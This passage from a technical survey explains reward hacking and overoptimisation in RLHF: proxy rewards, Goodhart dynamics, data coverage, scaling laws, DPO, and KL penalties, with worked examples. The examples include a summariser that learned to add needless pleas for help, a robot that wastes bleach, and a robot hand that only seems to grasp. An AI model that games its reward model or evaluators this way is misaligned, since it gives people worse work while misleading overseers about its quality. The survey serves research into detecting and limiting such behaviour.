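$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

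A proxy reward is *unhackable* on a set of policies if it never ranks a policy above one that is better under the true reward. It may still rank the two as equal.

If policies can choose at random, a change in policy can raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward even when the proxy ranks every answer correctly. Suppose answers A, B and C are truly worth 1, 0.6 and 0, and the proxy scores them 1, 0.8 and 0. A policy that gives A 70% of the time and C 30% of the time earns 0.7 under both rewards. Switching to B every time raises the proxy reward to 0.8 and lowers the true reward to 0.6. With A and C fixed at 1 and 0, any proxy score for B other than 0.6 creates the same problem for some mixture of A and C. The proxy must therefore get the relative size of every gap between answers right, and a proxy trained on comparisons from real raters will hardly ever do that.

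Skalse and colleagues prove that the same restriction holds even among policies within any fixed distance of the best one, and among those that nearly always take the same action. In both sets, a policy's probabilities can still vary a little in every direction, which is enough for some mixture to expose the error.

A finite list of policies leaves more room. For any true reward, and any such list whose policies don't all behave identically, an unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean:

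- Each room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.
- The attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. Rewarding each room equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone.

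The theorem shows that a safe proxy exists, but it doesn't guarantee that a developer will learn one. The reward model in the 1,000-answer example is hackable even if the policy must always give the same answer. Removing the faulty answer from the list would fix this, but the developer would have to know which answer was faulty.

Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. It counts every reversal, including those involving policies with low proxy reward and high true reward that training is unlikely to find. For example, they note that a robot learning to wash dishes probably won't learn to solve climate change. The definition also makes no assumption about the path training takes, so a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice.

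### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) study how a policy changes during training in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. In a finite environment, the points for all policies fill a solid shape with flat sides, whose corners are policies that never choose at random. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's expected reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction. The angle between two directions measures how much the two rewards disagree, and it is zero when the rewards rank all policies identically.

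Training on the proxy moves the point roughly straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Eventually the point reaches a side of the shape and can't continue straight. It then slides along that side in whichever direction still raises the proxy reward, which may lower the true reward.

Suppose a cleaning robot meets dirty and clean floors equally often, whatever it does. Let x be the share of dirty floors it cleans and y the share of clean floors it bleaches. The true reward is 2x − y, because bleaching a clean floor is wasteful. The proxy reward is 3x + y, because the designer rewarded the use of bleach.

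| Stage of training | Dirty floors cleaned | Clean floors bleached | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Point reaches a side | 100% | 67% | 3.67 | 1.33 |
| End | 100% | 100% | 4.00 | 1.00 |

At first the robot gains mostly by cleaning more dirty floors, which raises both rewards. Once it cleans all of them, it can raise the proxy reward only by pouring more bleach.

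Karwowski and colleagues found such a rise and fall in 19.3% of their experiments, which used small artificial environments such as grids and random decision problems. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with a random one, so the figure doesn't measure how often errors from human raters cause a fall. The experiments do show that a fall doesn't require a specially chosen proxy.

If a developer knows that the angle is at most θ, training can stop before the true reward falls. It should stop when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the gain from moving straight in the proxy's direction. In the robot example, the angle is 45 degrees and moving straight gains 3.16 per unit, so the threshold is 2.24. Sliding along the side gains only 1 per unit, so training stops at a true reward of 1.33.

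In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the estimated angle might start to fall, even though most would keep rising. The guarantee also fails if the actual angle is larger than the developer's estimate.

A small angle doesn't ensure a small fall in true reward, either. In the 1,000-answer example, the angle is only 12 degrees. On the straight path, the 900 correctly scored worthless answers disappear first, and the true reward rises from 0.099 to 0.98. Then the faulty answer replaces the good ones, and the true reward falls to 0.

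### Coverage: the data must include what the policy will do

Reward models are likely to be most wrong about behaviour that is rare in their training data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse how this affects the policy. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the dataset is fixed. As the number of comparisons n grows, the error of the usual fit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. However, this error is weighted by how often each kind of difference between actions appears in the data, so differences that raters rarely saw hardly count. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n greater than 1.

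A simpler example shows how more data can fail to help. Answer A is worth 1, while B and C are worth 0. Raters compare A with B 10,000 times and C with B only once. A wins about 73% of its comparisons, so its fitted score is close to 1. C is no better than B, so it has an even chance of winning its one comparison. If C wins, the best fit gives it the highest score the developer's settings allow, and the policy chooses C. The expected regret is therefore 0.5, and another million comparisons between A and B would not reduce it.

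A *pessimistic* method instead judges each policy by the lowest reward that is plausible given the data. A's 95% margin is about ±0.05, so its lowest plausible score is about 0.95. C's single win is compatible at the 5% level with a score as low as −2.9, so the pessimistic policy chooses A. In Zhu and colleagues' four-action problem, the pessimistic policy's regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with high probability.

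Pessimistic methods still need the data to cover some policies well, but they need less coverage than maximising the fitted reward directly. Direct maximisation is safe only if the data cover every answer that might wrongly score highest. For a pessimistic method, it is enough that the data cover the best policy, because the method penalises the others for uncertainty. If the data don't cover the best policy, the guarantee applies to whichever policies they do cover. The drawback is that an excellent answer may lose to a mediocre one because raters have seen the mediocre one more often.

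In this model, the data cover a new answer if its features combine differences that raters have already judged, even if no rater has seen that answer. The data for Tien and colleagues' feeding robot lacked such coverage for positions behind the patient's head.

The pessimistic method is hard to apply directly to neural networks. Zhu and colleagues suggest using existing approximations or penalizing the policy for moving away from the starting policy. Another option is to collect new comparisons after the policy changes. If raters made 5,000 random comparisons among the 1,000 answers, the faulty one would appear in about ten of them, and only about once against a good answer. After training, the policy gives only the faulty answer, so comparing its answers with one another would show raters two copies of the same text. Comparing them with the starting policy's answers would set the faulty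 answer against a good one about 10% of the time, or nearly 500 times in 5,000 comparisons. This is a strong reason to include a reference policy in the comparisons, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do.

### Which errors affect training

The results on average error describe a policy that fully maximises the learned reward. Real training improves a particular starting policy in small steps and may never reach the maximum. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study which errors matter along the way. In their simplest case, the policy has a separate adjustable number for each answer, and a higher number makes that answer more likely. Training changes the number for answer y at the rate

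$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) its learned reward and V the policy's current average learned reward. An answer therefore gains only if it scores above the average, and it gains faster if the policy already gives it often. Shang and colleagues use this to sort errors by their effect:

| What the reward model does | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
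| Scores a bad answer above the best one | Harmful: can lead to reward hacking |
| Gives a middling score to a bad answer that is more common than the best one | Harmful: the policy can get stuck on the bad answer |
| Gives a wrong score that is still below the policy's starting average | Benign, unless the answer is the best one |
| Gives a wrong score to an answer that the policy almost never gives | Benign |
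| Gives a low score to a mediocre answer that is more common than the best one | Beneficial: the policy avoids getting stuck on the mediocre answer |

Surprisingly, some errors in a reward model can speed up training. In one simulation, the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the mediocre answer starts out more common than the best one, training on the true reward first concentrates the policy on the mediocre answer and then stalls. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves directly to the best answer. The time saved can provably be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

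Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half a point for each constraint met could lead the model to learn only the easy one, whereas rewarding only answers that satisfied both could teach it both. In some cases, though, the half points worked better.

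Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that overly optimistic rewards are exactly the harmful errors in this scheme. That is broadly right and supports their decision to lower excessive scores first, but a reward model can also do harm by underrating the best answer.

Shang and colleagues prove that errors on rare answers are benign up to a chosen training time if the misjudged answers are rare enough at the start, in the sense that training on the learned reward and on the true reward gives nearly the same policy. But the maximum initial probability allowed for those answers shrinks exponentially as the chosen time grows. For the 1,000 answers, with scores halved to fit the theorem's range, the guarantee that the two policies differ by at most one percentage point lasts about 0.3 units of training time. By then, training has changed every answer's probability by less than 0.1% of its original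 value, so the guarantee doesn't cover a full training run in this example.

The training equation shows that the outcome depends on how the policy generalises. If every answer has its own number, the faulty answer initially gains probability about twice as fast as each good one, and faster still as it becomes more common. The true reward rises slowly from 0.099 to about 0.17, far short of the 0.98 on the straight path, and then collapses to 0.

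Now suppose the 99 good answers share all their features, so that any update that makes one more likely makes them all more likely. Together they initially gain about 47 times as fast as the faulty answer. By the time the policy gives good answers 99% of the time, the faulty one has dropped from one answer in 1,000 to about one in 90,000 and has almost no further effect on training. The reward model and its highest-scoring answer are the same in both cases.

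Language models generalise between similar answers, so an error on a single answer is probably less dangerous than the 1,000-answer example suggests. But bad answers can also share features. If a reward model overrates every answer that contains an apology, training makes all of those answers more likely, and they were not rare before training.

### Why the more accurate model can be the worse teacher

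Even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can train a policy badly, by making it learn too slowly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace this to *reward variance*, the spread of scores among the answers the policy currently gives. If likely answers all score nearly the same, training barely shifts the policy toward the better ones. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long.

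Ranking accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are. Suppose 1,000 answers all differ in value. One reward model ranks them perfectly but gives almost identical scores to the ones the policy is likely to produce. Another scores the best answer far above the rest and ranks the remaining 999 backwards. The second model orders only 999 of the 499,500 pairs correctly, or 0.2%, yet the policy that maximises its score gives the best answer. Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training with one whose accuracy is this low.

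The gaps between a reward model's scores for likely answers matter relative to the overall scale of its scores. Multiplying every score by 10 would raise the variance, but developers commonly normalise scores, which removes the effect. The size of these relative gaps depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one language model may barely distinguish the answers of another. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy reward sometimes worked better than training on the gold reward because the proxy had higher variance.

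However, reward variance doesn't reveal hacking. In the 1,000-answer example, the variance is 0.089 for the true reward and 0.093 for the faulty one, so a developer who checked only the variance would slightly prefer the faulty model.

Shang and colleagues tried to build a better test from their categories. Their *harm-aware accuracy* does not count a ranking mistake if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average, since such answers usually don't become more common. Luo and colleagues used a similar comparison with the average to check robot rewards. To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the gold reward.

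Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to mistakes about improbable answers didn't consistently help, although such mistakes should matter little according to the theory. Shang and colleagues conclude that adjusting ranking accuracy may not be enough to evaluate reward models reliably.

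## How true quality changes as optimisation increases

If a policy can gain proxy reward while losing true reward, a developer needs to know how far training can go before that happens. *Overoptimisation* is training past that point, where true quality falls as proxy reward rises. The point is hard to predict from theory for a language model, because it depends on errors in the reward model that nobody can list in advance. Researchers have therefore located it by experiment, optimising policies to different degrees against the same reward model and judging the results by another standard.

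### Summaries that improved and then got worse

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. RLHF improved the summaries. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries.

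The researchers trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty. Raters compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation increased, raters' approval fell further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their reward model scores rose.

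One of these policies had reached a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Its summaries of posts about a landlord, a roommate and a lost job followed the same template, including the misspellings and a closing plea for help. They still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

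Another test suggests where the pleas came from. The researchers took posts from a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories without asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the posters' own summaries. A later reward model of the same size scored the version with the needless question higher about two thirds of the time. If the earlier reward model had the same bias, the policy probably learned to add pleas because they raised its score.

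The learned reward was still a better target than ROUGE, the hand-written metric it replaced, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Optimising for ROUGE also led to overoptimisation, with quality peaking sooner and at a much lower level than under the learned reward.

### A reward model in place of the raters

Each point on such a curve requires many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a large reward model as the source of both the training labels and the final verdict. Their experiment has four steps:

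1. The gold reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, scores pairs of answers to the same prompt. The answer with the higher gold score always wins the comparison.
2. Smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learn from 90,000 of these comparisons. Another 10,000 serve as a test set.
3. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters optimises its score from one proxy.
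4. At each stage, the researchers record the proxy score, the gold score and the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The gold score has no influence on the policy except through the proxy's training labels.

The scores were shifted so that the starting policy averages 0, and the gold scores were scaled to have a variance of 1. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the gold model is usually made much larger than the proxies to imitate the way real human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

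### Best-of-n sampling

Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxies using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, they used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged and keeps whichever of n answers has the highest proxy score, so a larger n means stronger optimisation.

The KL divergence of best-of-n has an exact formula if no two answers tie. Let u be the share of the policy's answers that score lower than a given answer, so that u is 0.5 for the median answer and close to 1 for the best. Best-of-n makes an answer at position u more or less likely by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 2, for example, the best answers become twice as likely, the median answer stays as likely as before, and the worst almost disappear. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the answers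 that best-of-n selects gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The divergence is 0.19 for n = 2, 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Even at n = 60,000 it is only 10, compared with 250 for the policy that wrote about the gymnast.

The table shows what best-of-n chose for one riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? The proxy had 12 million parameters.

| n | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
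|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score cannot fall as n increases, while the gold score rises and falls. A smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts. The gold score can also be wrong. In the last row, the gold model rated the pothole above the usual answer, a sponge.

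### The shape of the curves

Gao and colleagues measured a policy's distance from its start as d, the square root of the KL divergence. They found that these formulas fit the average gold score R:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

The first is for best-of-n and the second for reinforcement learning. In both, α governs the initial gain per unit of distance and β how quickly the proxy's errors erode it. The values depend on the reward model and its data. (This β has nothing to do with the coefficient of the KL penalty.)

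For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where it reaches α²/4β. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is a score of 1 at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4 the score is back to 0, so the selected answers are no better than unselected ones, but reaching that point would take about 24 million samples per prompt. A better reward model that halved β would double the height of the peak and move it to d = 4.

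For reinforcement learning, the loss grows with the logarithm of distance, so the peak is flatter. The whole gain is gone when the policy's KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fit the data, not because a theory implied them. But they settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000.

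True quality falls only if the proxy's errors grow as the policy moves away from the answers on which the proxy was trained. For example, a proxy might keep rewarding length when extra words no longer help. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to such errors. Random error alone would not cause a fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects equally for quality and for noise, so half of any gain in proxy score is real and true quality never falls.

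The same KL divergence reflects different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. Best-of-n only chooses among answers from the starting policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy in steps, each building on the last, and some of the changes add to the KL divergence without affecting either score. Reinforcement learning therefore needs much more KL divergence both to improve a policy and to overoptimise it, so a safe KL limit for one method does not indicate a safe limit for the other. The methods look more alike when compared at the same proxy score, and in that comparison reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that, at equal reward, raters judged summaries from the two methods about equally good.

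### Larger reward models and more data

With the amount of data fixed, true quality peaked higher and later when the proxy reward model was larger. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size of proxy, and only β fell as the proxies grew. Small and large proxies were therefore about equally useful at first, but the larger ones remained reliable for longer. The coefficients changed smoothly enough for Gao and colleagues to predict the peak from the proxy's size.

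More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't improve the gold score, but using four times as many did. Larger proxies didn't need substantially less data than smaller ones to cross this threshold, but the researchers warn that this result contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be peculiar to their setup. They also found no formula as clean for the effect of data as for that of model size.

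A policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimised no sooner than one with 1.2 billion. It started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is mildly reassuring, since one might expect a more capable policy to find the proxy's errors faster. But the result comes from only two policy sizes, and Gao and colleagues thought neither policy was capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model.

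### What a gold reward model leaves out

These experiments measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model but leave out the gap between the gold model and what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. If raters approve of a robot hand that only seems to grasp a ball, a gold model trained on their choices will reward it too, and the gold score will keep rising while the robot learns the trick. True quality could therefore peak before the gold score does.

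The gold and proxy models may also make some of the same errors, because both started from GPT-3 language models. A shared error doesn't show up as a difference between their scores. The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, which no group of raters achieves.

Some evidence closer to real feedback comes from a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, which Lambert describes in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. The researchers split a preference dataset in half, fitted a reward model to each half, then trained a policy on one model and tested it on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. The final scores still came from a model, and mistakes shared by the raters would have influenced both halves. The summarisation study remains more direct evidence because people judged its overoptimised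 policies.

Researchers still use the gold design to compare algorithms. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) reports a peak gold score of 1.20 for PPO and 1.27 for the newer algorithm GRPO. Developers can't see such a peak without a gold model.

### How much a given number of comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues left open how the best achievable quality depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer based on a simple model of the problem. There is a large stock of possible answers, and the true reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons and lets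 the policy move at most a KL divergence of K from a starting policy that chooses without regard to reward. The average gain in true reward is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain twice, and the smaller bound applies.

**The KL budget.** A general inequality limits how far a policy can raise the average of any quantity by moving a distance K from its start. Applied to the reward, multiplied by any positive number t, it gives

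$$t \cdot \text{gain} \;\le\; K + \log \mathbb{E}_0\!\left[e^{t(R-\mu)}\right] \;\le\; K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

where 𝔼₀ is the average under the starting policy, whose answers have ordinary, normally distributed rewards R. Dividing by t and choosing the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, √(2K)/σ, gives a gain of at most σ√(2K). This matches Gao and colleagues' finding that the gold score at first rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

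A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data give no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is μ. The policy therefore can't do better than picking the truly best of those 2pM answers. The largest of N independent normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, because very high draws are rare. The 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an answer outside the data, which has an expected gain of zero.

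Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes close to the upper bound. The developer picks about √(2M) answers and has raters compare every pair once, which is enough to find one of the best. For large budgets, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the bound, even if raters make Bradley–Terry errors.

Because of the logarithm, additional data helps very little. The table covers the case where every answer suits the prompt (p = 1) and K is large enough not to matter. The last column gives the n at which best-of-n would reach the largest KL divergence the data can support.

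| Comparisons (M) | log(1 + 2M) | Upper bound on gain | Equivalent n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6.4 | 3.58σ | 1,600 |
| 3,000 | 8.7 | 4.17σ | 16,000 |
| 30,000 | 11.0 | 4.69σ | 160,000 |
| 300,000 | 13.3 | 5.16σ | 1.6 million |

With 3,000 comparisons, the bound is 4.17σ. Using 300,000 raises it by only 24%, and doubling it would take about 650 trillion. The bound also suggests that K, the KL divergence allowed when optimising the policy, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a hundred times as much data justifies increasing K by only about 4.6 units.

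To test the predicted effect of data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs. They then used 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers each, to find the highest average gold score achieved at any n.

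With error-free labels, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97–99% of the variation in this peak. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a curve proportional to √M and 57.1% for a straight line. When the researchers flipped about a third of the labels, the a + b√(log M) curve explained about 95–96%. The results held for best-of-n and for an idealised version of reinforcement learning that reweights the sampled answers.

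The evidence is strong for slow growth but weaker for the exact formula. With the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as its square root, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. With the larger proxies, the square root fitted better when the labels were clean. Because a and b were fitted freely, the fit tested the shape of the curve but not the height of the bound. Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of about 8, so with p = 1 the KL budget would hold the bound at 4σ from about 1,500 comparisons onwards. The measured peak kept rising far beyond that number of comparisons, so the policies can't have been at the bound throughout.

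The model's most important idealisation is that rewards are independent, so a developer who learns that one answer is bad learns nothing about a nearly identical one. Real reward models generalise, and in the experiment they had to, because none of the test prompts had appeared in the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues use p as a stand-in for generalisation between prompts, but they don't measure it. If quality instead depended on a few known features, as in Zhu and colleagues' analysis, a moderate number of well-chosen comparisons could determine the quality of every answer, and only the KL budget would limit the gain. Rewards may also not be normally distributed, and selection would be more valuable if a few answers were exceptionally good. The theory also assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs without knowing anything about their rewards, which rules out new comparisons that target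 what the policy has learned to do.

The bound stops rising once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), but it doesn't predict that quality will fall. The evidence for a fall comes from experiments like those of Gao and colleagues. Aouad and colleagues used no human raters and trained no policies, and they name both as next steps.

### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without first fitting a reward model, so it might seem to leave nothing to overoptimise. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π ∝ π_ref · e^(r/β). Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two answers, which leaves a loss that depends only on the policy:

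$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here y_c is the answer the rater chose, y_r the one they rejected, β the coefficient of the KL penalty, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The policy contains an implicit reward model, which can be wrong in the same ways as a separate one.

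In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summarisation task. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β. Instead of a gold reward model, they used GPT-4 to judge whether a summary was better than the one in the dataset.

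Quality rose and then fell with all three methods. When β let the policy move far, quality often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO did best, and its largest model showed little or no overoptimisation. This is likely because IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two answers' implicit rewards, while DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The result for the largest IPO model shows that overoptimisation need not appear within the range a developer uses, although Lambert calls it unavoidable in RLHF.

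Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall as d increases, but don't establish the exact shape of the curve.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to how little the DPO loss constrains the policy. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and raters have compared only A with B, choosing A. One trained policy might give the three answers 72%, 8% and 20% of the time, and another 9%, 1% and 90%. Both make A nine times as likely as B, so the loss is identical, even though the second policy usually gives an answer that no rater has seen. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model would at least score C. DPO generates no answers during training, so its loss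 does not reflect how often the policy would give C.

The training measures were also poor indicators of quality. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy at predicting preferences was almost unrelated to the quality of the summaries. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) makes the related theoretical point that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward. Smaller models relied more heavily on length, but correcting for length didn't stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

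Later work has partly returned to using a separate preference model. DPO does better on benchmarks when developers run it in rounds, generating and labelling new answers between them. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) reports controlled experiments in which much of this advantage comes from the explicit preference model that labels the new answers. Zhang's method trains such a model first and then transfers the model's judgements to the policy. It performs about as well as DPO in rounds and takes about 42% less training time. However, higher benchmark scores don't show that overoptimisation starts later, and the explicit model is still a proxy whose errors the policy can learn.

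## Keeping the policy where the reward model is reliable

Overoptimisation begins when a policy moves to behaviour that the reward model scores inaccurately. Developers can keep the policy close to behaviour the raters have seen, usually with a KL penalty. They can also improve the reward model so that it scores more of the policy's new behaviour correctly.

### How much the KL penalty helps

The analysis of sycophancy and the DPO loss both rest on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Written out with Z, the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1, it is

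$$\pi^{*}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To see that no policy does better, substitute π* into the training objective. For any policy π,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*.

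In the example with 1,000 equally likely answers, 99 are good and correctly score 1, one worthless answer scores 2, and the other 900 score 0. Training to the optimum at different values of β gives these results:

| β | KL divergence | Share of faulty answer | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 1.75 | 17.6% | 0.97 | 0.62 |
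| 0.1 | 6.86 | 99.6% | 2.00 | 0.004 |

A moderate penalty makes the policy more than six times as good as it was, even though the same reward model would make it useless without one. The formula multiplies the weight of each good answer by e^(1/β) and the weight of the faulty one by the square of that. Because there are 99 good answers, together they remain more common than the faulty one until β falls below about 0.22.

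The best β is about 0.29, but the developer can't find it from the learned reward, which keeps rising as β falls. The best β also depends on the size of the error. If the reward model scored the faulty answer 3 instead of 2, the true reward at β = 0.3 would be only 0.11. The best β would then be about 0.5, with a true reward of only 0.36.

Even if the reward model scored every answer correctly, the penalty would keep the policy from earning the available reward of 1. The policy would earn 0.75 at β = 0.3 and 0.23 at β = 1. A developer who sets β = 1 for safety gives up more than three quarters of the possible improvement and gets almost the same result from the good reward model as from the faulty one.

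### Rare answers with enormous scores

A KL penalty limits how much more often the policy can give an unusual answer, but this is little protection if giving it occasionally is enough to earn a high average reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

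Suppose that, for large x, the reference policy's answers score above x with probability 1/x². One answer in a million then scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise matches the reference policy, raises its average reward by at least about 10, while its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.08. Answers that score above a million can produce the same gain with a smaller divergence. The policy needs to give them only once in 100,000 times, which lowers the KL divergence to about 0.00015.

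If the high scores are errors, true quality has hardly changed, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. This is impossible with light tails. For example, if scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the average score can rise by at most 0.4 at a KL divergence of 0.08.

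Kwa and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result: if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. Without independence, a weak penalty can ruin the policy even when the error has no heavy tail. This happens with the 1,000 answers, because the only overrated answer is worthless. If the reward model overrated good answers as often as bad ones, some good answers would score 3 and the policy would choose those. They acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of quality.

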